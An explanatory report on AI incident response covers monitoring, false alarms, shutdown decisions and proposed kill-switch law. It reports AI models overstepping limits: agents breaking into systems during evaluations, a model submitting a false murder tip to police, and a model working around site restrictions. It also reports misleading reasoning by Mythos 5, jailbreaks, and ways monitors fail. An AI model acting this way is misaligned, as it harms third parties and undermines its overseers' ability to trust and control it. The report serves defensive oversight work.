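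The right-hand column shows what the contract has to cover. The bank needs an emergency number that the developer answers at any hour, notice before the model changes, access to the relevant records, and a warning when other customers report the same fault. If another software company sits between the bank and the developer, both contracts need these terms. National Law Review advises companies to review their terms with model developers on notice, cooperation, confidentiality and indemnity. A regional bank may not have the bargaining power to get all of these terms from a large developer, in which case it can give the agent less to do.

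O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to let a developer restrict or withdraw a model, and to require customers with safety-critical uses to have a fallback. A bank might ask to be on the list of customers who keep their access during a restriction, but being on the list doesn't guarantee access. In another of their scenarios, attackers learn to get around a model's filters, and the developer withdraws the model even from customers on the list because the attackers might break into their accounts.

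The fallback could be an older model, ordinary software or people. If the bank relies on clerks who each settle 40 disputes a day, it needs 12 of them to handle the agent's 480 daily disputes. Suppose it has only six trained clerks, who can settle 240 a day. If 120 of the daily disputes involve stolen cards, the clerks settle those first and then 120 of the other 360, so the backlog grows by 240 a day. After five days it reaches 1,200, which would take ten days to clear at 120 a day. A bank that promises every customer an answer within ten days can therefore manage without the agent for about five days. It could last longer with more trained clerks, but it would have to train them before an incident starts.

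The bank must also decide how long to keep its logs and how to stop their automatic deletion during an incident. Anthropic recognised only in August that one of its models had been involved in a January incident. A company that deletes logs after 90 days would have had little left to study by then. Keeping logs longer can conflict with privacy rules, and National Law Review sensibly recommends resolving that conflict before an incident.

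### Drills

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which the people named in a plan work through an invented incident and say what they would do. In-Q-Tel's version takes 60 minutes. Brennen describes participants playing roles and making decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while officials are using it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. There is no attacker or visible failure, and participants have to decide what to do about the tool before anyone knows how wrong it is.

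The bank could run its own version in an hour. The exercise might start with a customer who mentions a refund she never asked for. Ten minutes later the group hears that there have been 40 more. Then nobody answers the developer's emergency number, and a journalist calls to ask whether customers' data are safe. The organiser notes every question nobody can answer, because each one points to something missing from the plan.

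The bank needs a live drill to check that the stop mechanism works, because talking through a response does not test it. In the drill, the on-call manager cuts off the agent on a quiet Sunday and somebody times it. The drill also shows whether the clerks can still log in to the old system and whether anything else stops working when the agent does. The bank has to warn the clerks beforehand, since real customers will be waiting for answers.

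The evidence that drills improve responses to AI incidents is indirect. In computer security, much of it comes from the drills' organisers, who can be expected to report success. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024) lists stronger preparedness among the achievements of a national exercise. It also finds, more specifically, that established relationships are key to effective coordination even in a highly automated field. These relationships may be the most dependable benefit, because people who have already met in an exercise know whom to call.

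CISA also drew three lessons from helping a federal agency deal with an intrusion, one of which, according to its advisory, was that the agency had never tested its response plan. Bennet (2026), in *CISA Shares Cyber Incident Lessons to Strengthen Federal Network Defense*, reports that CISA again stressed the need to test plans regularly after its own cloud keys were exposed. Neither case shows how much difference a test would have made, because neither includes a comparison with a similar agency that had tested its plan.

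Evidence from medicine supports keeping a written procedure within reach. In a 2013 trial, Arriaga and colleagues put 17 operating-theatre teams through 106 simulated surgical crises. The teams missed 23% of the recommended life-saving steps when they worked from memory and 6% when they had checklists. The trial measured what teams did in simulations, not whether patients survived.

The evidence for rehearsal is more mixed. Draycott and colleagues found in 2006 that the proportion of babies born in poor condition at a Bristol hospital roughly halved after the hospital began regular emergency training for all its maternity staff. A later randomised trial of similar training in Scottish maternity units found no clear improvement. The Bristol hospital may have trained its staff unusually well, or something else there may have changed at the same time.

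Maternity teams also rehearse a small number of known emergencies with established treatments. A bank doesn't know how its agent will fail, so memorising a particular sequence of steps helps it less than practising the parts that nearly every incident shares, such as reaching the person in charge, stopping the agent and starting the fallback.

### How ready organisations are

Outsiders can judge a company's plan only by what the company publishes. OpenAI's new protocol covers several items in the bank's plan, but OpenAI hasn't published its severity scale, so outsiders can't check which behaviour would lead to a stop. A plan can also fail in practice, as OpenAI's earlier one apparently did during the summer.

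Organisations starting from nothing can borrow from CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026), an industry document. It contains sample playbooks for problems such as tampered training data, and a matrix of security team roles.

Claims about how well deployers are prepared are mostly impressions. Brennen says that few organisations are prepared for AI failures. Saul, in the abstract that NIST published, says that organisations are deploying AI faster than they are updating their response plans. Both work with organisations that have these problems, so their view is plausible, but neither gives figures. Because so few organisations have measured their readiness, a bank can't learn much by comparing itself with others, and can learn more by asking the manager on duty this Sunday who is allowed to stop its AI agent, and how.

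## Noticing an incident and declaring it

A manager can use her authority to stop an agent only once she knows that something is wrong. Before that, a system has to record what the agent did, a monitor or a person has to pick that record out from thousands of others, and someone has to judge that it shows an incident and declare it. In several incidents in 2026, this took months, although the evidence was in the operator's logs all along.

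The earliest of three break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations dated from April and went unrecognised for at least 85 days. For nearly all of that time, nobody was looking for such incidents. Anthropic began reviewing its old transcripts on July 23, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. It says that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped, and that both it and its testing partner could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly.

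### What the logs contain

Suppose the regional bank's agent refunds a customer $180 at 2:14 in the morning. The payment log shows the time, amount and account, and the agent used its own valid login, so a security team looking for an intruder would find nothing to investigate. The log doesn't show whether the refund was right, because that depends on what the customer wrote and what the bank had told the agent to do.

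Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a log shows that an agent opened a file, but telling whether it had a reason to requires knowing its assignment. A software company's security chief says in the article that when an agent exists for 30 seconds to do a single job, his team may see the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent produced it.

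NIST's report on its May workshop, published in November, treats this as a general weakness. According to ExecutiveGov, the report warns that the usual monitoring of networks, individual computers and user accounts may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised actions by agents. All three can happen through a valid account and a permitted connection. One of the report's technical priorities is "reasoning-layer telemetry", which means recording what happens after an agent receives a task and before it acts on it. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to study how its general guidance on logs should change for AI.

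But an agent's written reasoning can mislead the people who read it. During one of the break-ins, Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it believed it was in a simulation, but Anthropic now doubts that it believed this. A reviewer who relied on the reasoning alone might have let the run continue. The bank can guard against this by comparing the agent's transcript with the payment system's records. The Mitiga executive who wrote in TechRadar recommends this sort of check.

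Keeping all these records is expensive and sometimes intrusive. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 250 participants in three NIST workshops and a review of 87 papers. Participants described logs scattered across many machines, the high cost of monitoring long agent tasks, and the danger that monitoring would expose private information. The bank faces that danger because its transcripts are full of customers' financial details. The report is a good guide to what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how often monitoring fails.

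### What should raise an alert

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six kinds. At the bank, each might catch a different problem:

| Kind of monitoring | Example at the bank |
|---|---|
| Functionality | The agent makes more wrong refunds after a model update |
| Operational | The agent stops answering at busy times |
| Human factors | Clerks approve the agent's suggestions without reading them |
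| Security | A customer's message contains a planted instruction |
| Compliance | The agent refuses refunds that the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | One group of customers is worse off across thousands of cases |

A traditional security team covers the fourth kind and perhaps part of the second. Unless the bank makes somebody responsible for the other four, it may have excellent security monitoring and still learn from its customers that refunds were wrong.

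An alert about wrong refunds also requires a baseline, which is a measure of what is normal, and a threshold for how large a departure from it should trigger the alert. Suppose the agent makes 200 refunds a day and usually gets four wrong. Chance alone would produce six or more wrong refunds on about one day in five, so alerts set at six would mostly be false alarms. The bank also may not know about all six, because it learns that a refund was wrong only when somebody complains or checks. Participants in NIST's workshops complained of both difficulties, and according to research cited by Rao and colleagues, verified answers to compare a system's output with are often late, costly or unavailable.

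IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior* reports that 43.6% of 525 security professionals at large organisations had difficulty defining normal behaviour for their AI agents, although 87% said their organisation had mostly or fully put behavioural baselines into practice. Both answers could be accurate if most of the baselines are for people, and the survey did find much better coverage of user sign-ins than of agents. Abnormal AI, which ran the survey, sells behavioural monitoring.

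The US agencies' practice 3 avoids part of this problem by starting from what an agent is allowed to do. The Vanguard USA reports that operators should define each agent's security boundaries and the scope of its actions. They can also place "canaries", decoys that an agent has no reason to touch, inside their systems. An agent that touches one has probably left its bounds, and operators can detect this without a baseline.

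Practice 3 lists four layers to monitor: the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network. The executive in TechRadar objects that it leaves out identity, meaning the accounts, permissions and access keys through which an agent acts. His objection is fair for the bank, whose agent does everything through such accounts. But an account log, like the payment log, records what the agent did but not whether the task called for it.

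Under Practice 4, operators should protect their monitors from interference and have both people and AI systems try to get past them. Without such tests, a month with no alerts could mean that nothing happened or that the monitor was broken. The agencies also want operators to have a policy for shutting agents down when a monitor fails or something tampers with it.

### A thousand false alarms

Even a monitor that works well can bury its readers in false alarms. Suppose a developer runs agents 100,000 times a week and five of the runs are incidents, which is close to the rate Anthropic first found in its cyber evaluations. The monitor catches 95% of the incidents and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs. In an average week it produces:

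- **Real alerts:** 5 × 0.95 = 4.75
- **False alarms:** 99,995 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
- **Share of alerts that are real:** 4.75 ÷ 1,004.7 ≈ 0.5%, or about one in 212

Monitoring for incidents runs into what statisticians call the base-rate problem. Harmless runs outnumber incidents by 20,000 to one, so even if a monitor wrongly flags only a small share of harmless runs, most of its alerts will be false alarms.

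An alert arrives about every ten minutes, day and night. If each takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all takes 251 hours a week, which is full-time work for more than six people. Someone who checks 32 alerts in a shift will see a real one about once every seven shifts. People in that job would very likely start closing alerts after a glance.

Catching more incidents would barely raise the share of alerts that are real. A monitor that caught all five incidents would add, on average, 0.25 real alerts a week, and the thousand false alarms would remain. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor would have to flag about 0.005% of harmless runs instead of 1%.

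The developer could instead add a second check, which examines only the flagged runs. Suppose it passes on 90% of the real incidents and dismisses 95% of the false alarms. Another possibility is to keep one monitor but apply it only to runs in which an agent contacted an outside system. Suppose there are 2,000 of those, including four of the five incidents. The results for an average week are:

| Arrangement | Incidents caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real | Hours of checking |
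|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor on every run | 4.75 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 251 |
| With a second check | 4.3 | 50 | 8% | 14 |
| One monitor with a narrower trigger | 3.8 | 20 | 16% | 6 |

The second check removes most of the work but causes about one more missed incident every two weeks. It works only if the two monitors make different mistakes. If both are similar models examining the same transcript, the second is likely to confirm many of the first one's false alarms. The narrower trigger produces the fewest alerts, but it misses the incident that involved no outside contact.

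Developers can examine the remaining runs later without waking anyone. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI monitors go through transcripts after the event, and human reviewers judge what the monitors flag and decide how to respond. Review after the event is too late for the most dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, introduced in August, that looks for agents trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm then interrupts a test, which is usually a minor problem.

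The share of alerts that are real also determines whether to stop an agent before checking. For the bank's manager, stopping refunds was worthwhile if the chance of a real fault exceeded 5%. When 0.5% of alerts are real, as with the single monitor, she should check first. When 8% are real, as with alerts that have passed the second check, she should stop the refunds and then check.

The bank handles only 480 disputes a day, so the single monitor would raise about five false alarms a day, which one person can read. But if incidents were as rare as in the developer's case, a real one would appear about once every six weeks, after some 200 false alarms. The bank could occasionally add an invented incident to the alerts to check whether anyone was still reading them properly.

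### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. It claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model was inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

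The website's spam filter caught the tip, so it never reached an investigator. Officials haven't explained why. If the filter hadn't caught it, detectives might have spent time on a witness who did not exist. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police on October 7, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

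Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms or worked around restrictions, and says all of them had minimal real-world impact. Anthropic found the cases in the review that began in July. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, the review at first looked mainly at cyber evaluations that were supposed to have no internet access, and Anthropic later extended it to tests on real websites and to its own staff's use of Claude.

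Anthropic started searching five days after the tip, but it first searched other records, those from the hacking tests. Starting there was reasonable, since an agent could do the most damage in those tests, although it left a less dangerous kind of test unexamined for weeks.

More monitoring of the same kind would probably not have found the tip sooner. The classifier that Anthropic introduced in August looks for escapes and unexpected internet access, and this agent was supposed to be on the web. A monitor that compared the agent's actions with its instructions might also have missed the tip, because nobody had forbidden the agent to submit forms. A simple rule that alerted someone whenever a test agent submitted a form to a real website would have caught it. The rule would produce few false alarms if few tests need to submit such forms. But someone at Anthropic would first have had to decide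 that submitting real forms was outside the agent's task, which is the sort of boundary operators should define under practice 3.

Anthropic ended the test and added a validation step for future tests. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

### Who notices first

People affected by an AI agent often see only the effect of its actions, and sometimes not even that. The Philadelphia police had the tip for 81 days without knowing that an AI model had written it, and two companies hadn't noticed Claude's intrusions. During the case involving those intrusions, a public software registry automatically removed a harmful package about an hour after Claude uploaded it, but Anthropic learned of the upload only through its own review.

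Each of the other possible sources has been the first to detect something in at least one incident. OpenAI staff noticed something in May, but their observation led to no action. An automated alert led AISI to its incident within days, and independent researchers traced some of the OpenAI agents' activity. No single source is dependable, so an operator needs one place that receives reports from all of them and one person who has to read them. Rao and colleagues note that users may not report a problem if reporting is burdensome or if they don't know they can. Participants in the NIST workshops asked who can act on what monitoring finds, and the question remains open.

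Published delays are hard to compare because they often measure different things. The executive in TechRadar lists 72 days for the Philadelphia tip, 84 days for OpenAI's notice to Australia and roughly four months for Google to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model. The first is a detection time, the second includes the time to tell the victim, and the third ends with confirmation. An operator that wants to shorten its delays should record when an incident began, when somebody first saw a sign of it, when somebody declared it and when the victim learned of it.

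### When to declare

Declaring an incident means someone with authority decides that the response plan now applies, and at what severity level. People then take up their assigned roles, and staff preserve the logs. Until someone declares an incident, each person who has seen something odd may assume someone else is dealing with it. One participant in NIST's workshops said it was unclear what the plan was once monitoring had detected an anomaly. The incident criteria that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend would help settle this beforehand.

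There are good reasons to declare an incident on weak evidence. Early signs are nearly always ambiguous, and an agent can go on acting while people wait for proof. A manager can withdraw a mistaken declaration within an hour, but if she waits an hour to declare, she may never recover the payments an agent makes in the meantime. A declaration also brings together people who each know part of what happened, which OpenAI needed in May and June. A junior employee is also more likely to speak up if she only has to show that something looks wrong.

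The argument against is mostly about false alarms. A developer that declared an incident for each of a thousand weekly alerts would always be in an emergency, and its staff would soon stop treating declarations as urgent. If every declaration also stopped colleagues' work, some employees would keep their doubts to themselves. Investigations also take time. Just over half of the organisations in Abnormal AI's survey typically took at least four hours to resolve an anomaly after detecting it, though that figure includes anomalies unrelated to AI.

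How high the threshold for declaring an incident should be depends largely on what a declaration triggers. A declaration that wakes the chief executive and stops every agent needs a high threshold, but the threshold can be low if one manager opens a case, saves the logs, suspends the agent's riskiest permission and has an hour to confirm or close it.

The bank can estimate the cost of the cheaper version. Suppose it opens ten false alarms a month, and each takes two people one hour at $50 an hour per person, for a total of $1,000 a month. A faulty agent paying refunds at its maximum rate of $12,000 an hour through an unwatched weekend would cost $576,000. The low threshold would pay for itself if it prevented one such weekend in 48 years, or one in about five years if the agent paid out at a tenth of that rate. A developer with a thousand alerts a week can make the same estimate for the roughly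 54 that remain after a second check.

With a low threshold, many cases will be closed within the hour, and a real incident can be closed by mistake, as happened at OpenAI on June 27. The bank could require whoever closes a case to write down what explains the behaviour, and to get a second person's agreement if the only explanation is that the agent was supposed to be running.

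## Limiting, rolling back or shutting down a system

Once someone declares an incident, responders have to decide how much to switch off, often before they know whether one customer is abusing the model or the model itself is faulty. Withdrawing the model from everyone needlessly disrupts other customers if only one is abusing it, but blocking one customer leaves the others exposed if the model is faulty.

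### From blocking a user to withdrawing a model

O'Brien and colleagues list 20 deployment corrections in five groups, ordered roughly from mildest to strongest. The times below are estimates for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, and they assume the developer has already built and tested the controls.

| Correction | What it stops | Time to apply | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
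| Limits on users: blocking some, or admitting only approved ones | Misuse by people the developer can identify | Minutes | Innocent people in a blocked group lose the service | Abusers open new accounts or take over approved ones |
| Limits on the amount of use, such as prompts per hour | Harm that needs volume, such as mass-produced propaganda | Minutes | Heavy users have to wait | One request is enough to do the damage |
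| Limits on capabilities, such as filters on outputs | One dangerous kind of output | Minutes for an existing filter, weeks for retraining | Some legitimate work becomes impossible | Users find a way around the limit |
| Limits on uses, such as a ban on medical applications or web browsing | Harm in one setting or through one tool | Minutes for a tool, days for a ban | Customers lose products built on that use | The developer can't see what customers do with the model |
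| Withdrawal | Everything the developer's own copies do | Minutes to hours | Every application that depends on the model breaks | Copies exist elsewhere, or the harm is already done |

A developer can combine these corrections, for example by letting outside auditors use the full model while everyone else gets a restricted one. But it should be careful about claiming to have removed a capability. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training a model to refuse questions about pathogens steers it away from dangerous answers, but the capability may still be there for someone who finds the right prompt.

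A developer can also withdraw a model to different degrees, by taking it off the market, cutting power to the machines that run it, promising not to release it again without an independent review, or destroying it. Destroying the model is a poor first step because practice 5 of the US agencies' guidance is for operators to preserve a model's weights for the investigation.

Companies have withdrawn models quickly when little depended on them. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive posts, and Meta removed Galactica, which made up scientific facts, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw a model once customers have built it into many other products.

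### What stopping an agent involves

Cutting an agent off from its model prevents new decisions but doesn't stop what the agent has already started. A payment it scheduled for midnight will still go out, and a program it launched on another machine will keep running.

The agencies' practice 6 deals with these leftovers. According to National Law Review, operators should automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents. They should also revoke the credentials the agents accessed, rebuild compromised environments, and close any route by which an agent could return, such as a backdoor in code or a hidden communication channel. The credentials to revoke include passwords that nobody gave the agent, because it can use any password it has read. Revoking credentials usually comes first because it is quick. Rebuilding has to wait until someone has copied the evidence, because it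 would erase any that remained.

An operator can revoke only the credentials it controls. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which summarises an article sponsored by the security vendor BeyondTrust, describes a leak at OpenCode in October 2026. The company told some users of its hosted service that their access keys for outside AI providers had leaked. It said 1.4% of users were affected, and some of them reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the account holder can cancel such a key, through the company that issued it, and may not know about the leak.

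A Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar recommends giving every agent its own short-lived credential. If the credential expires after an hour and the agent can't renew it itself, the agent loses access within the hour even if nobody notices a problem.

Undoing an agent's actions takes longer than stopping it. Suppose the regional bank's agent misbehaves for an hour, in which it freezes 30 cards, pays 40 refunds and sends 70 messages, one of them containing another customer's statement. Staff can unfreeze the cards in minutes. They have to check the refunds one at a time, since some were probably correct, and some of the customers who received money by mistake will have spent it. They can send corrections, but they can't undo the disclosure of the statement. Rolling back the agent's software would reverse none of these actions, so the bank has to plan separately for stopping the agent and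 for undoing what it did.

### When stopping is worth the cost

The bank's manager already had a simple version of the rule for deciding when to stop refunds. In general, an operator should stop a system when:

Probability that the incident is real × harm of continuing > cost of stopping

Suppose a developer loses $200,000 for each day its service is off, and a real incident would do $10 million of harm a day. Shutting down is then worthwhile if responders think the chance that the incident is real is above 2% ($200,000 divided by $10 million). At 3%, the expected harm of continuing is $300,000 a day, so stopping saves $100,000 a day on average. At 1%, the expected harm is $100,000 a day, so they should keep the service running while they investigate.

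Other industries already halt work on weak evidence when the possible harm is large. O'Brien and colleagues mention that AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly each paused COVID-19 trials after a participant fell ill, though the illness might have been unrelated to the product.

As models become more capable, the possible harm rises, and as customers come to depend on them, so does the cost of stopping. The two changes push the break-even probability in opposite directions:

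| Situation | Harm per day | Cost of stopping per day | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 million | $200,000 | 2% |
| More capable model | $40 million | $200,000 | 0.5% |
| More dependent customers | $10 million | $800,000 | 8% |
| Both | $40 million | $800,000 | 2% |

In the last row, the developer should stop at the same probability as before, but a mistake costs four times as much. With a 3% chance of a real incident, leaving the service on costs an average of $400,000 a day more than stopping it. Good evidence about whether an alert is real and a good fallback are therefore both more valuable. If a fallback brought the cost of stopping back down to $200,000, the threshold for stopping would fall to 0.5%.

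The rule changes when a milder correction is available. Suppose that, in the starting situation, the developer can switch off one tool, which costs $20,000 a day and prevents 80% of the harm, or $8 million. Doing that beats doing nothing if the probability of harm exceeds 0.25%. A full stop would prevent the remaining $2 million of harm at an extra cost of $180,000, which is worthwhile only above 9%. Between 0.25% and 9%, the developer should switch off only the tool, but without that option it would have to close the whole service at 2%. This is the best argument for building milder controls before an incident, since a developer that can only turn everything off will either do so too often or wait too long.

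The rule has two weaknesses. First, responders can't reliably tell a 2% chance from a 5% chance during an incident, so they should work out the thresholds beforehand from the share of past alerts that turned out to be real. Second, a developer may count only its own losses. If outsiders would suffer $9 million of the $10 million in harm, such a developer will calculate a break-even probability of 20% instead of 2% and keep running systems that everyone else would want it to stop.

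### A rollback that took a day

In April 2025, OpenAI successfully rolled back an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. According to OpenAI, the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing it to ChatGPT users on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday had decided that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday, April 28, it began returning users to the previous version. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

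OpenAI had a working earlier version and ran the model on its own servers, so users didn't have to install anything. Hardly anyone could have come to depend on an update that was a few days old. The rollback could not take back the advice the model had given over the weekend. OpenAI might have avoided the episode, because some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because its other tests looked good.

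Withdrawing GPT-4o entirely was much harder. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users had relied on it for over a year. They protested so strongly that OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days. As the stopping rule would predict, withdrawal had become more difficult as users grew more dependent on the model.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted much longer, roughly 18 days, and followed a US government order rather than a decision by Anthropic that the model was faulty. The order, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, required it to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two newest models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign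 staff, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that evening.

The concern was apparently a jailbreak, a way around a model's safety rules. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that it involved the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for hacking tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, and that Anthropic called the problem narrow. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) says the order reportedly followed a report from Amazon that described a jailbreak giving access to Mythos 5 and made the White House worry about China. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, says the government concluded that the guardrails were insufficient to prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents.

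The order called for a limit on users, the first kind of correction in the table. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that it did not call for a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no way to check the nationality of all its users. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), summarising an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, describes the result as a de facto global shutdown. OpenAI was able to block ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 because an internet address gives a fair idea of where someone is, though not of their citizenship. A mild correction can therefore turn into the strongest one if the developer lacks the information to apply it.

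Anthropic left its other models running, including Claude Opus 4.8, so customers could use an older model instead. Because Fable 5 was so new, many presumably still had software that worked with its predecessors. A customer that had already tested its agent on Opus 4.8 could have switched in an evening, but those that had chosen Fable 5 for work the older model couldn't do had to wait, go to a competitor or do the work by hand.

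The length of a suspension also matters under the stopping rule. At $200,000 a day, an 18-day suspension costs $3.6 million, compared with $200,000 for a one-day rollback like OpenAI's. OpenAI knew what was wrong with its update and how to fix it, whereas the letter Anthropic received did not explain the problem, so Anthropic had to guess what would satisfy the government.

### Models that nobody can recall

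A developer can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights, because people who have downloaded the files can run the model on their own computers, copy it, retrain it and pass it on. Their requests never reach the developer's servers, so the developer can't block their accounts or filter the model's output. It can remove the download page, publish a warning and release a repaired version, but the old copies will still work. A leak of secret weights has the same effect.

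Companies that host the model for others can stop offering it, which may cut off many ordinary users, but determined abusers are the most likely to have kept a copy. Other developers can still use a published or leaked model to improve their defences. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company obtains a leaked model that attackers are using to get past the company's filters, and trains its detection systems against it.

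A deployer that runs such a model has full control of its own copy. If the regional bank ran one, it could stop the model at any time, return to a saved version, limit what the model could reach, or put a filter in front of it. No developer or government could switch the model off remotely, so the bank would be safe from a suspension like that of Fable 5. But the bank would have to do much of the work a supplier would otherwise do. It might not be told that other users had found a dangerous fault, and it would have to install any repair the developer published. A bank with a small technical staff may be better off with a hosted model and a good fallback.

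### Agents that clean up after themselves

Some researchers want agents to handle part of the response on their own. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) describe a system that checks for incidents after each step an agent takes. Developers write rules in ordinary language that specify which tool triggers a check, what counts as an incident, and what to do about it. In one example, the check runs whenever the agent executes code. If there is a copy of a sensitive file in an unprotected folder, the agent deletes it, makes sure that no other copies remain, and abandons its original task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

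Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with three kinds of agent, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5, and gave them tasks designed to lead to harm. Many tasks caused none, because the agent refused or failed. Adding up the results for each category of task gives these totals:

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents | Detected | Put right | Recurrence blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 750 | 567 | 542 (96%) | All 122 that could be | 535 (94%) |
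| Controls a simulated household robot | 250 | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Uses a web browser | 210 | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

On average, AIR took between 17 and 38 seconds to recognise an incident and respond, depending on the kind of agent, but it made harmless tasks take 40–44% longer.

The high success rates need qualification. In the coding tests, Xiao and colleagues counted a remedy as possible in only 7 of the 25 categories. The other categories, which included posting sensitive files online, accounted for 78% of the incidents. In those cases, AIR could only try to prevent a repetition. The researchers also based the rules on the test's own descriptions of the risks, so the results are weak evidence of how AIR would handle unforeseen incidents. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, detection fell to 85% for the coding agent and 89% for the browser agent, and some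 of its remedies were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file.

AIR raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks, but a system with a 3.5% false-alarm rate would do the same about one time in twenty. Even a 1% rate would cause AIR to abandon about a thousand useful tasks a week for a developer with 100,000 weekly runs.

AIR's most serious limitation is that the agent judges its own conduct and carries out its own clean-up. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on how well the agent reasons, and suggest referring uncertain cases to people. That would help with an agent that makes honest mistakes. But an agent that knowingly exceeded its instructions might report no problem, so an operator worried about control incidents needs a way to stop the agent without its help.

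### Automatic or human-approved shutdown

A shutdown can be automatic or wait for a person's approval. The main argument for automatic shutdown is the speed at which agents can act. O'Brien and colleagues favour automation where harm is irreversible, as when someone is copying a model's weights out of the company. Commercial pressure also can't delay an automatic shutdown.

The argument for requiring human approval is that software can shut a system down when it shouldn't. The software may not have data showing that a hospital is relying on the system at that moment, and it responds to false alarms the same way as real ones. If the developer with a thousand false alarms a week shut down its whole service for an hour after each one, the service would never be on, since a week has only 168 hours. An attacker who learned what triggers the stop could also use it to take the service down.

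Stock exchanges combine automatic action with human judgment. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, US exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes, which gives people time to think. This happened four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time. The same arrangement suits AI agents. Software can stop a single run or suspend a risky permission at once, because doing so by mistake does little harm, while a person decides whether to withdraw the model from all users. The automatic shutdown of affected runs in Practice 6 follows this pattern. The operator still has to decide what happens if that person doesn't answer, and for a dangerous enough agent the default should be to stop.

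### The kill-switch bill

In the United States, some legislators want the government to be able to order a shutdown. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would require companies to maintain the ability to restrict or shut down their most powerful systems. The companies, rather than the government, would carry out any order.

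The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company that offers them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Examples include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, or a system's unintended conduct killing at least ten people or doing $100 million of damage. The order would have to be proportionate. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Disobeying could cost it up to $20 million a day.

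That fine would give a company a financial reason to consider harm to outsiders that it would otherwise ignore, which is probably the best argument for the bill. Lieu's own argument rests on the Fable 5 suspension. He says the government had to improvise with a trade rule and had no options between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world". His bill mentions milder steps, such as slowing a system down or moving customers to an earlier version, but it only tells the department to consider requiring them.

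In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a power quickly enough. He also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety. The first objection is convincing for an attack that lasts hours, but less so for something like OpenAI's incident, which went on for weeks. CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that compulsory switches would endanger critical infrastructure. The Clipper chip was a 1990s encryption device with built-in government access. The comparison is a little unfair, since companies would control the AI switches and can already withdraw the models they host. But a tested way to turn off a widely used model would certainly attract attackers.

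Reason also calls the bill a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident, the break-in at Hugging Face. The draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the bill can't have begun as a reaction to it.

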